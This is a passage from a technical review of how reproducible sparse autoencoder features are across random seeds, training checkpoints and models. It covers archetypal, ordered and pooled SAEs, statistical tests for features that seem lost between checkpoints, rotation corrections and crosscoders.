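To test this, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions. The table converts their distances into average one-to-one cosines.

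| Training method | DINOv2: agreement | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia 160M: agreement | Pythia 160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

With the shared start, the ordinary SAE agreed more than the archetypal one on both models and reconstructed better, so restricting the directions lowered agreement here. The restriction worsened reconstruction slightly on DINOv2 and greatly on Pythia. This is consistent with the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

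Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts. The mean cosine distance to the nearest match fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. They distinguish this convergence, which they call stabilization, from stability, which is agreement at the end of training. A shared start can produce stability by itself, so only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features.

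The restriction should help little, because it limits how long a feature vector can be but still allows every direction. Once the activations are centred, their mean is at the origin and the cluster averages surround it, so any short enough vector is a weighted average of those cluster averages. The encoder can make up for a short feature vector with larger feature activations.

The second criticism concerns the metric. Suppose two perpendicular vectors of length 1 both have the same offset of length $m$ added to them, perpendicular to both. Their cosine becomes

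$$\frac{m^2}{1+m^2}$$

which is 0.8 for $m = 2$, enough for a match between unrelated directions. Before centring, different cluster averages had a mean cosine of 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2. After centring, both were close to zero.

Fel and colleagues state that they standardized the activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. Other code may have produced the published figures, so this criticism is less certain than the one about the starting weights, which doesn't depend on whether the activations were standardized.

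Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The criticism is limited because Brzozowski and Chung used only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, and didn't search for better settings.

They also leave open whether archetypal SAEs have other benefits, and Fel and colleagues have some evidence that they do. One test, which bears on fidelity, measured how closely features align with the directions that a model's final layer uses to recognize each class. For a vision transformer and the largest dictionary, the average best cosine was 0.50 for archetypal SAEs and 0.29 for TopK SAEs. Another test, closer to correctness, used collages of known objects to measure how accurately a single feature detects each object. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs scored about 95% and TopK SAEs 81%. Neither study ran these tests on an ordinary SAE that started from the cluster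 averages, so the starting point might explain these gains too.

Brzozowski and Chung propose constraining the encoder instead, in *Aligned Training* (2026). Their method gives each encoder row a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction, as correct strengths require, by computing the row from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

$$w_i = a_i + (1 - a_i \cdot d_i)\, d_i$$

If only feature $i$ is present, at strength 2, the encoder now outputs 2 for it, ignoring biases. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs agreed with each other more than ordinary TopK SAEs did from early in training, and the gap widened over time. Brzozowski and Chung also report better reconstruction and fewer dead features, so their own tests show no tradeoff for the greater agreement.

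### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

A shared initialization can make SAE features match even when nobody intends it. This may have happened with Gemma Scope, the collection of Gemma 2 SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues aligned between layers, since Paulo and Belrose report that these SAEs all started from one seed.

If two of these SAEs have the same size, the same seed probably gives them the same starting weights. Feature 500, for example, then starts with the same direction at layers 12 and 13. Adjacent layers have similar activations because each layer adds to the previous layer's output, so both copies may train into similar features. If their starting weights were independent, the two might have become different features.

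The alignment is probably not all due to the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2 features with a match in the next layer are mostly stable, meaning they recur under nearly every seed, so their matches can't depend much on a shared seed.

Counting the matched features that have the same index in both dictionaries would help show how much the seed contributes. With independent initializations, a one-to-one matching would produce about one such pair by chance, whatever the size of the dictionary. Hundreds of pairs would be evidence that the shared initialization contributes to the alignment. Until someone separates the two effects, the alignment between these SAEs is weak evidence of how often their features would recur under a new seed.

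### Putting the features in order

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations with its whole dictionary and also with several smaller sets, such as its first 100 features alone. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this to every possible cut. If $\hat{x}_{\ell}$ is the reconstruction from only those active features that are among the first $\ell$, and $p(\ell)$ is the probability of cutting there, an ordered SAE minimizes

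$$\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\ell} \rVert_2^2$$

Ordering the features doesn't itself increase overlap, because matching already undoes any shuffling, but nested losses can also fix rotations that the ordinary loss leaves open. An ordinary linear autoencoder with few features learns only the subspace with the most variance. A nested loss, with the features kept perpendicular, also fixes the individual directions, because the first feature alone has to capture as much variance as possible. This fails where variance is equal in all directions, as in the evenly filled plane.

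According to a theorem by Wang and colleagues, any SAE with the lowest nested loss should have exactly the true features, ordered by frequency, if the data has nonnegative strengths and the true dictionary meets the spark condition. The theorem seems to need a further assumption.

Suppose concept 1 occurs on 60% of inputs and concept 2 on the other 40%, always at strength 1, and their directions have a cosine of 0.8. The SAE has two features, one active at a time, and half the cuts keep only feature 1. If each feature represents one concept, concept 2 has an error of 1 whenever the cut removes feature 2, so the average loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the encoder uses feature 1 for both concepts, the error on concept 2 is always 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the average loss is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. The nested loss is therefore lower when the two concepts are merged. Since every seed has the same loss,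 different runs could well learn the same merged feature.

Ordering did help in Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, which had 100 concepts in 80 dimensions. The table gives average one-to-one cosines over ten seeds.

| SAE type | Agreement between seeds | Recovery of true concepts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed cuts | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

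The TopK dictionaries matched each other more closely than they matched the true features. Ordered SAEs also had the lowest error, which surprised Wang and colleagues because ordering restricts the possible solutions. In a follow-up based on Song and colleagues' simulations, ordered SAEs had worse reconstruction than the alternatives and about the same level of agreement.

Ordered SAEs showed a smaller benefit on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 features. Their features agreed less across training runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs over the whole dictionary, and more only among the earliest features. Their advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with randomly varied cuts ended somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared versions with similar loss.

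### Training SAEs to agree, and pooling what they share

Agreement can also be part of the training objective. Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs together and pushes them to learn similar features. The idea, as Jedryszek and Crook explain, is that features found in several runs are more likely to be real. But once training rewards agreement, overlap within the group is no longer independent evidence that a feature is real. A fairer test would train a second group separately and measure the overlap between the two groups.

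Another approach trains ordinary SAEs independently and combines them afterwards. The simplest version, which Gadgil and colleagues (2025) call naive bagging, joins whole dictionaries together, unstable features included. Gerasimov and colleagues select features instead, in four steps:

1. Go through the features of several SAEs and add each one to a pool unless it has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a feature already there.
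2. Estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the source SAEs.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappear most often.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

On GPT-2, the new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and nearly the same explained variance. Four source SAEs were enough to select mostly features that recur often. When Gerasimov and colleagues started from the least recurrent features instead, the SAE reconstructed worse than one trained from random weights for the same number of tokens.

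Other benchmark scores changed little. The average description score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while scores on two tests of removing specific information from the model fell from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09. So the main drawback is the computing needed to train the source SAEs. Changing the loss to give more weight to directions with little variance also reduced instability, but it made reconstruction substantially worse.

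Pooling can't fill a dictionary of this size with stable features alone. An ordinary GPT-2 dictionary has about 8,500 stable features, and they are mostly the same in every run, so pooling adds few new ones. But the pool contains about twice as many features that appear in half the runs as any single dictionary does, so the most recurrent intermediate features make up the rest of the selection. In one example, the least recurrent selected feature had a reappearance probability of about 0.3.

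The brief training then moved some features to lower probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. If so, improving reconstruction can reduce agreement between seeds, even with this method. Pooling also doesn't test whether features are correct, since a wrong feature found with every seed would rank near the top.

### Predicting recurrence from one run

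Training extra SAEs takes a lot of compute, and many published SAEs have only one run. Lim and colleagues tested whether statistics from a single dictionary can predict which features recur. In their Pythia 70M SAEs with $k = 64$, they compared the stable features with those that had no match in either of the other two seeds. They excluded features that had a match in only one other seed and features that were rarely active.

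A logistic regression on six statistics predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the probability that the regression ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Activation frequency alone gives 0.610.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | Drop when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Rise in reconstruction error when the feature is removed | 0.802 | 0.002 |
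| Mean activation when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Neighbour crowding is a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recur more often. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought features in a crowded region would have more freedom to rotate.

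Crowded features might simply be easier to match. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other seed's whole dictionary, which preserves every angle within it but destroys any correspondence with the first. No rotated pair reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the best-matched features as stable, keeping the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501), so density alone doesn't explain the result.

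The finding fits poorly with Gerasimov and colleagues' low-rank account, in which unstable features lie in a shared low-dimensional region and each seed produces different directions there. Twenty directions spread evenly around a plane are 18 degrees apart, so each has neighbours at a cosine of 0.95. If such regions cause instability, features with close neighbours should recur less.

Crowded features have real counterparts in other seeds, which are active on much the same tokens. Lim and colleagues compared activity because a new seed is likely to place some direction near a crowded feature. If the matches were only such arbitrary directions, the account could still hold. The rotation can't rule this out, since it moves the crowded regions along with the features in them. Stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while second-best matches had at most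 0.03. In the most crowded tenth of features, the correlation with the match was even higher, at 0.95.

The two findings may be compatible, because the activation check concerns stable features and the low-rank account concerns unstable ones. The unstable region in GPT-2 also has about 500 effective dimensions, far too many to force features close together. If feature directions were random, the chance formula for nearest matches implies that the 1,600 unstable features in 500 dimensions would be about as crowded as the 8,500 stable features in 620. The conflict is mainly with the version of the account that assumes a small subspace, as in the synthetic plane.

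Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run learns features for. Incomplete training could also contribute to the link between crowding and recurrence. A feature that has moved little from its random start will usually be isolated, with a crowding score of about 0.15 in this setup, and will rarely have a match in another run. This would fit their finding that recurrence is easier to predict after only 50 million tokens (AUROC 0.937), when few features have settled.

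The classifier transfers well to similar SAEs. Trained on Pythia 70M, it scored about 0.85 on Pythia 160M and 0.82 on Pythia 410M, close to classifiers trained on those models directly. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range, which raised the score to 0.77. A classifier trained at 50 million tokens scored only 0.70 at 1 billion tokens. Nobody has tested the classifier on other types of SAE.

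Its score also can't be read as the probability that a feature will reappear, because its training gave stable and unstable features equal total weight, whatever their real proportions, and left out many of the features in between. A researcher with a single published SAE could use the score to identify features whose absence at a later checkpoint would mean little. To claim that the model no longer represents percent signs, they would still need to train SAEs with more seeds and count how often the percent-sign feature reappears.

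## Comparing checkpoints with separate or reused dictionaries

A researcher who wants to know whether a model stopped representing percent signs between two checkpoints can train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, apply one SAE unchanged to both, or train an SAE on the first checkpoint and then retrain it on the second. All three designs can produce both false positives and false negatives.

| Design | What stays fixed | Possible false change | Possible false constancy |
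|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE for each checkpoint | data and settings | a different seed gives different features | features match because they share starting weights |
| One frozen SAE | the whole dictionary | a concept's direction moves away from its encoder row | a new concept has no feature |
| SAE carried forward | each feature's index and starting point | the SAE is still settling | retraining is too short to move a feature |

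### A new SAE for each checkpoint

The main problem with training a separate SAE on each checkpoint is that the features depend partly on the random seed. To follow features through training, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted one dictionary to all checkpoints jointly (a crosscoder), because matching features between separately trained dictionaries is error-prone. They used separate SAEs only for comparison.

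Using the same seed at both checkpoints doesn't solve the problem. If the model and everything else are unchanged, training repeats itself and the overlap is 100%. The researcher still can't tell from this how far the dictionary would move if the activations changed slightly, since a slight change could lead training to a different local optimum. As with Gemma Scope, features could also match partly because of the shared seed. With different seeds, the researcher can at least measure how much disagreement to expect.

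### One frozen SAE for every checkpoint

In a frozen SAE, each feature has the same encoder row and decoder direction at every checkpoint, so there is no need to match features between checkpoints. The seed still matters because it determined which features the dictionary contains.

A frozen feature can stop activating even though the model still represents its concept. Suppose the encoder row is a unit vector along the percent-sign direction, the encoder bias is −0.5, and percent signs have strength 1. The feature's activation is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If training rotates the percent-sign direction by $\theta$ without changing the strength, the activation becomes $\cos\theta - 0.5$, which is 0.21 at 45 degrees and zero at 60.

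A dictionary reused from an earlier checkpoint can miss concepts that are new in the later one. If the later model represents a new concept along a direction that no encoder row detects, the concept shows up only as reconstruction error. If that direction partly lines up with an old feature, the new concept could instead look like increased use of the old one.

Comparing the base and chat versions of a model tests how well a frozen SAE transfers between them. The table shows results for SAEs with about 131,000 features on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, measured on ordinary text.

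| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active features per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 68.1% |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 60.9% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 52.6% |

The base SAE explains 8 points less of the chat model's variance than the chat model's own SAE does, but its reconstructions preserve the chat model's predictions nearly as well, with a loss of 1.80 compared with 1.78. Much of the base model's structure therefore seems to survive chat training. These two measurements don't show which concepts survive, because a dictionary could lose many rare features without much effect on either.

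The results also exclude a small set of tokens (fewer than 1%) with unusually large activations. With those tokens included, the base SAE explains only 32.2% of the chat model's variance. On Gemma 1 2B, whose weights changed unusually much in chat training, frozen SAEs transfer badly even without such tokens. Each model had only one SAE, so the results don't measure variation between seeds.

### Auditing an erased concept

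In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use frozen SAEs to compare image generators before and after an edit meant to remove a concept, such as cats. They train the SAEs only on the original model's activations, then use them to encode activations from both models.

For each feature, they measure how much its activation differs between pairs of prompts that are identical except that one says "cat" and the other "dog". If $\mu_N$ is the average difference in the original model and $\mu_E$ the average in the edited one, the persistence of the feature's response is

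$$R = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{sign}(\mu_N)\,\mu_E}{|\mu_N|},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where clip limits the value to between 0 and 1. A feature whose activation is 2.0 higher for cats in the original model and 0.5 higher in the edited one has $R = 0.25$.

Shi and colleagues pick 30 features that respond consistently to the concept in the original model and weaken most after the edit. They then add those features' original responses to the edited model's activations and check whether the concept returns. It returned in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, counting a combination as a success if the concept returned under either of two rules for choosing layers. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but artistic styles and copyrighted concepts returned in only 14 of 39. They call the results exploratory because some test results influenced the method.

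In a later test on cats, with the procedure fixed in advance, an automatic detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images from the edited model. It found none when random features were added instead.

If adding a direction brings an erased concept back, that doesn't show the edited model had kept the concept, because the added direction carries information from the original model. When a cat-erased model was prompted for dogs, adding a cat direction produced detectable cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 for random features. So the layers after the edit can still use a cat direction, but the model may no longer produce that direction itself.

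Shi and colleagues trained one dictionary per layer, each with a single random seed, and left out a planned measure of stability across seeds. With another seed, the list of weakened features could be quite different.

The list also depended heavily on the inputs. An image generator works in steps, and each model's next input depends on its own previous output, so the two models soon process different images. When Shi and colleagues gave both models identical inputs in the cat experiment, the new top-ten lists at three layers shared only two, two and four features with the original lists. In total, 8 of 52 distinct features were shared, or 15%. The features on the original lists still weakened under identical inputs, so the main finding held. A language-model comparison has the same problem if each checkpoint generates its own text, but researchers can avoid it by running both checkpoints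 on the same text.

### An SAE carried forward through training

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, propose SAE-Track, which starts each SAE after the first from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. In their main example, on layer 4 of Pythia 410M, they train the first ReLU+L1 SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the later ones on 15 million each. Each feature therefore develops directly from the feature with the same index at the previous checkpoint.

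They find that features for single tokens, such as "century", exist from the start, while features for broader concepts form gradually. Some features change meaning during training. At the first checkpoint, one was active on "firm" meaning either "solid" or "company", but by the end it was active only when the word meant "company".

The first checkpoint has random weights, so a "century" feature that persists from step 0 may only detect the word in the text. Good reconstruction wouldn't rule this out, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often reconstruct activations from random and trained Pythia models about equally well.

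Xu and colleagues also report that decoder directions keep drifting after a feature's meaning has settled. Some of that drift could come from continued training of the SAE rather than from changes in the model. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia 70M, far more features matched across seeds after 1 billion tokens than after 50 million, so features can take very long training to settle. The later SAEs in the Pythia 410M series add roughly 800 million tokens of training to the first one's 300 million. The SAE features might have drifted during that added training even if the model had stopped changing at step 0.

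This is hard to rule out because Xu and colleagues compare each feature's direction with its direction at the final checkpoint, so the cosine has to reach 1 at the end whatever caused the movement. A simple control would be to repeat the whole series on copies of a single checkpoint. Any drift in that series would come from the SAE alone, and only drift beyond that amount would be evidence of change in the model.

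Carrying an SAE forward can also hide change. If a similar concept replaces an old one, the old feature may adapt to the new concept and keep the same index. Also, 15 million tokens may be too few for an unused feature to become useful again.

Xu and colleagues justify the method partly with a theorem that activations change by less than some small $\varepsilon$ in each training step if the learning rate is low enough. But the changes over $n$ steps can add up to $n\varepsilon$, and their later checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, so the theorem gives little information about how similar neighbouring checkpoints are.

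Xu and colleagues trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint, and its loss, sparsity and explained variance were similar to those of the SAE carried forward from earlier checkpoints. They also started from the final SAE and retrained it backwards through the checkpoints, and features formed and aligned in much the same way overall. This is some evidence that the broad trends don't depend on which checkpoint comes first. Neither check shows that the same individual features appear, and Xu and colleagues don't report repeating the series with other seeds. They acknowledge that two trainings on the same activations can diverge, and they describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics, not for strictly tracking features.

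Carrying an SAE forward to a later checkpoint takes far less data than training a new one. Retraining the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model raised its explained variance on that model from 32.2% to 65.4%, counting tokens with unusually large activations. Training a chat SAE from scratch took 800 million tokens and reached 69.4%.

### How many features go missing by chance

For example, at the average reappearance probability of 0.75 that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2, about 4,096 of a dictionary's 16,384 features would have no match in an SAE trained on the later checkpoint, even if the model hadn't changed. A researcher could easily mistake them for lost concepts.

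Training five SAEs on the later checkpoint helps only for features that usually reappear. If the model hasn't changed and a feature reappears in each SAE with probability $p$, the chance that all $m$ later SAEs lack it is $(1-p)^m$.

| Reappearance probability | Chance of missing from all five | Expected number missing out of 16,384 | Later SAEs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 10 billion | almost 0 | 3 |
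| 0.95 | 3 in 10 million | 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 16 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 8% | 1,274 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 12,678 | 248 |

The third column assumes that every feature in the dictionary has the probability shown. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which accounts for testing many features at once. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, each feature's chance of going missing must be below 0.05 / 16,384, or about 3 in a million. Meeting this threshold takes five later SAEs for a feature with probability 0.95 and 25 for one with probability 0.4.

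### Testing with several seeds at both checkpoints

In practice, the researcher doesn't know how likely each feature is to reappear, and training a few extra SAEs on the earlier checkpoint gives only a rough estimate.

A simple rule avoids the need for an estimate. Train one reference SAE and $m$ others on the earlier checkpoint, and another $m$ on the later one. Flag a feature of the reference SAE as lost only if it has a match in all $m$ of the other earlier SAEs and in none of the later ones. If the model hasn't changed, the probability of flagging a given feature is

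$$p^m(1-p)^m = \big(p(1-p)\big)^m \le \frac{1}{4^m}$$

because $p(1-p)$ is never larger than a quarter. With $m = 5$, the expected number of false losses is at most 16,384 / 1,024 = 16, whatever the features' probabilities are. With $m = 7$, it is at most 1.

By comparison, counting every feature absent from all five later SAEs as lost would give more than 1,200 false losses. Roughly 1,600 features in the GPT-2 dictionaries almost never reappear, and each has at least a 77% chance of being absent from all five. The requirement at the earlier checkpoint removes nearly all of these false losses.

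If the rule with $m = 5$ flags 20 features, the result is close to what chance could produce, but if it flags 300, most of them probably reflect a real difference between the checkpoints. The rule also misses many real losses, because a feature must appear in all five earlier SAEs to be flagged. A feature with a 0.95 probability of appearing in each SAE does so 77% of the time, and one with a 0.75 probability only 24% of the time.

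The researcher can also compare whole dictionaries. Suppose two SAEs from the same checkpoint share 75% of their features on average, and two from different checkpoints share 72%. A single comparison between checkpoints would show 28% of features missing, but 25% would be missing even if the checkpoint were the same. The difference is 3 percentage points, or about 490 features.

The researcher can test whether an excess like this is due to chance by shuffling the checkpoint labels. There are 126 ways to split ten dictionaries, five from each checkpoint, into two groups of five. If the checkpoint made no difference, the real split would have a 1 in 126 chance, or 0.8%, of showing a larger gap between within-group and between-group overlap than all the others.

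None of the studies of frozen or carried-forward SAEs above reports a test of this kind.

### What the test assumes

The SAEs need different starting weights so that the runs are independent, but every run must use the same text and settings. If the later SAEs also see the data in a different order, the researcher should vary the order among the earlier ones too.

The calculation also assumes that a feature's reappearance probability is the same at both checkpoints unless its concept changed, which could easily be wrong. Suppose the model learns 2,000 common new concepts between the checkpoints. SAEs of a fixed size may use features for these and drop the features for rarer old concepts, whatever the seed. The test would then count those old features as lost, although the model still represents their concepts. Training larger SAEs on the later checkpoint would show whether the missing features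 come back, but a fair comparison would need larger SAEs on the earlier checkpoint too.

Dictionaries at the later checkpoint may also be less reproducible. If two SAEs there overlap by only 50%, many features will go missing more often than runs on the earlier checkpoint suggest, so the researcher needs overlap figures within both checkpoints. To check the whole procedure, the researcher can train another group of SAEs on the earlier checkpoint and treat it as if it came from the later one. The number of features flagged as lost then shows how many false losses to expect from the seed, though not from a change in reproducibility.

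### Directions that rotate between checkpoints

If a concept's direction rotates by 60 degrees between checkpoints, its new features will have a cosine of about 0.5 with the old ones. That is below the 0.7 threshold for a match, so the concept will look lost however many SAEs the researcher trains.

A much smaller rotation can also break a match. The percent-sign features from two seeds have a cosine of 0.75. If the model rotates the concept by 25 degrees toward a direction perpendicular to both features, the cosine falls to 0.75 × 0.91 = 0.68, which is too low to count as a match. Features whose directions already vary between seeds are therefore the most likely to look lost after a modest rotation.

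Feature directions probably rotate more early in training than later. He et al. studied changes in the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activation vector into a score for each possible next token. They combined six measures of change, including how far feature directions rotate, and the combined score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 in all three Pythia models they studied, around 1% of the way through training. This result is about weights, whereas an SAE is normally trained on activations, but readout directions are also directions in the space of the last layer's activations.

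Rotating every activation together changes nothing about the concepts themselves. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so that each activation $x$ becomes $Qx$, and rotate every encoder row $w$ in the same way. Then

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w \cdot x$$

so every feature is active on exactly the same tokens as before. An SAE trained on the new activations can reach exactly the same loss with a rotated dictionary, but few of its decoder directions will match the old ones if the rotation is large.

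According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that an SAE trained on one of nine Pythia 70M models scores below zero when reconstructing another's activations, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. The two texts appear to describe the same experiments, and according to the post, nobody has tested the claim on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

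Both also report that the features look shared when compared by decoder cosine, despite the rotation. This is surprising, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should reduce the cosines to about chance level. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same weights. Checkpoints from one training run should differ much less than independent models, since each develops from the one before.

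A researcher can correct for a shared rotation by running both models on the same text and finding the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other:

$$\min_Q \lVert X_1 Q - X_2 \rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{with } Q^\top Q = I$$

An orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that brings $X_1 Q$ closest to $X_2$, where each row of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is the activation vector for one token. If $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X_1^\top X_2$, then $Q = UV^\top$. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that one such fit is enough to transfer SAE dictionaries between models without retraining. The fit can't correct for a single concept that moved relative to the rest, because it applies the same rotation to every activation vector.

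Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use a more flexible map, which can also stretch and shift the activations, to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. A flexible map helps save compute, but it can hide changes. If the later model has almost stopped using a direction, the map may stretch that direction until it looks as strong as before.

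### Comparing activations on the same text

Comparing when the features are active is a direct way to check for rotation. If the old percent-sign feature and a new feature are active on the same tokens, with proportional strengths, then both dictionaries have a percent-sign feature, even if the cosine between the two features' directions is zero.

| Decoder directions | Activations on the same text | Likely explanation |
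|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | no sign of change |
| Don't match | Match | the concept survives along a new direction |
| Match | Don't match | the direction survives, but different tokens activate it |
| Don't match | Don't match | the concept is gone, or the new SAE divides it differently |

Activation matching needs its own baseline from dictionaries trained with different seeds, since the best of 16,384 correlations will usually be higher than a typical one. A match also can't show that the model learned a concept, because a feature that fires on percent signs in a network with random weights could match one from the trained model.

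Part of SAE-Track compares activations in a way that rotation can't affect. For each feature, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens (in their contexts) that activate it most at the final checkpoint. They then compute how similar the model's own activations on those tokens are at each earlier checkpoint:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}\big(A_i^t\big) - \overline{\text{sim}}\big(A_{\text{random}}\big)$$

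Here $A_i^t$ is the set of activations on the chosen tokens at checkpoint $t$, $A_{\text{random}}$ is a set from randomly chosen tokens, and the bar means the average cosine over all pairs in the set. Rotating every activation leaves these cosines unchanged. Only the final SAE is used to choose the tokens, so differences between SAEs at earlier checkpoints don't affect the result.

The measure is better suited to finding new concepts than lost ones. When tokens are chosen because they activate one feature at the end of training, their activations will tend to be most alike at that point. A concept that disappeared earlier also has no feature in the final SAE. To look for lost concepts, a researcher could choose tokens with an SAE from the earlier checkpoint and see whether their activations become less alike later. Repeating this with SAEs trained from several seeds would show how much the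 result depends on the particular dictionary.

### Baselines in studies of different models

Researchers also need a baseline when they ask whether two different models have learned the same features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models by their activations on the same tokens. They then tested whether features that are close together in one model have counterparts that are close together in the other. Their measures ignore rotation, so they work for models with different coordinates.

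One study found high similarity between SAE features from the middle layers of several model pairs, such as Pythia 70M and 160M, or Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its main baseline pairs the same features at random. This comparison shows that the similarity is higher than chance, but not how close it is to the similarity between two SAEs trained on the same model.

The study compares SAEs trained on the same model, and also includes a comparison with an SAE trained on a randomized Pythia 70M. A claim that two models differ needs the same-model comparison. If two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B scored no higher than an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and another on Gemma 2 9B, the score would give no evidence that the models differ. The main results, however, rely on random pairing.

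Before scoring, Lan and colleagues also drop features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and keep only pairs whose most activating tokens have a word in common. This filtering raises the scores considerably. It is reasonable for testing whether shared features are arranged the same way, but the scores then describe only the features that passed, and don't show what fraction of either dictionary the models share.

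One comparison used a Gated SAE with 65,536 features for Llama 3 8B Instruct and a JumpReLU SAE with 32,768 features for Llama 3.1 8B. A difference found in that comparison could come from the models or from the SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Suppose a researcher found that 25% of the features in a Llama 3 8B dictionary had counterparts in another model's dictionary. If both figures used the same matching rule and dictionary size, changing the model would have lowered the overlap by only 5 points more than changing the seed, so the 25% figure alone would not show that the models have little in common.

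## Comparing models with one jointly trained dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two models together, which removes the need to match features between separate dictionaries. It computes one set of feature activations from both models' activations on the same token, then reconstructs each model's activations using a separate set of decoder directions for that model. If feature 907 detects percent signs, its directions in the two models are already paired because they share one feature activation, even if they are perpendicular.

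Both models also process the same text, in the same order, with the same settings. This removes several of the false differences that can arise from training a separate SAE on each model. But the dictionary still comes from one training run, and the loss determines which features appear to belong to only one model.

### One set of activations, two decoders

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which Google trained further to hold conversations. For each token, the crosscoder computes the activation of feature $j$ from both models' activation vectors:

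$$z_j = \text{ReLU}\big(w_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + w_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

It then uses the same $z_j$ in both reconstructions:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The decoder directions of an ordinary SAE usually have length 1. Here their lengths vary, because they show how much the feature contributes to each model. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

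$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the feature adds nothing to the base model, 0 means it adds nothing to the chat model, and 0.5 means its directions in the two models are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only feature can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

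The original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big)$$

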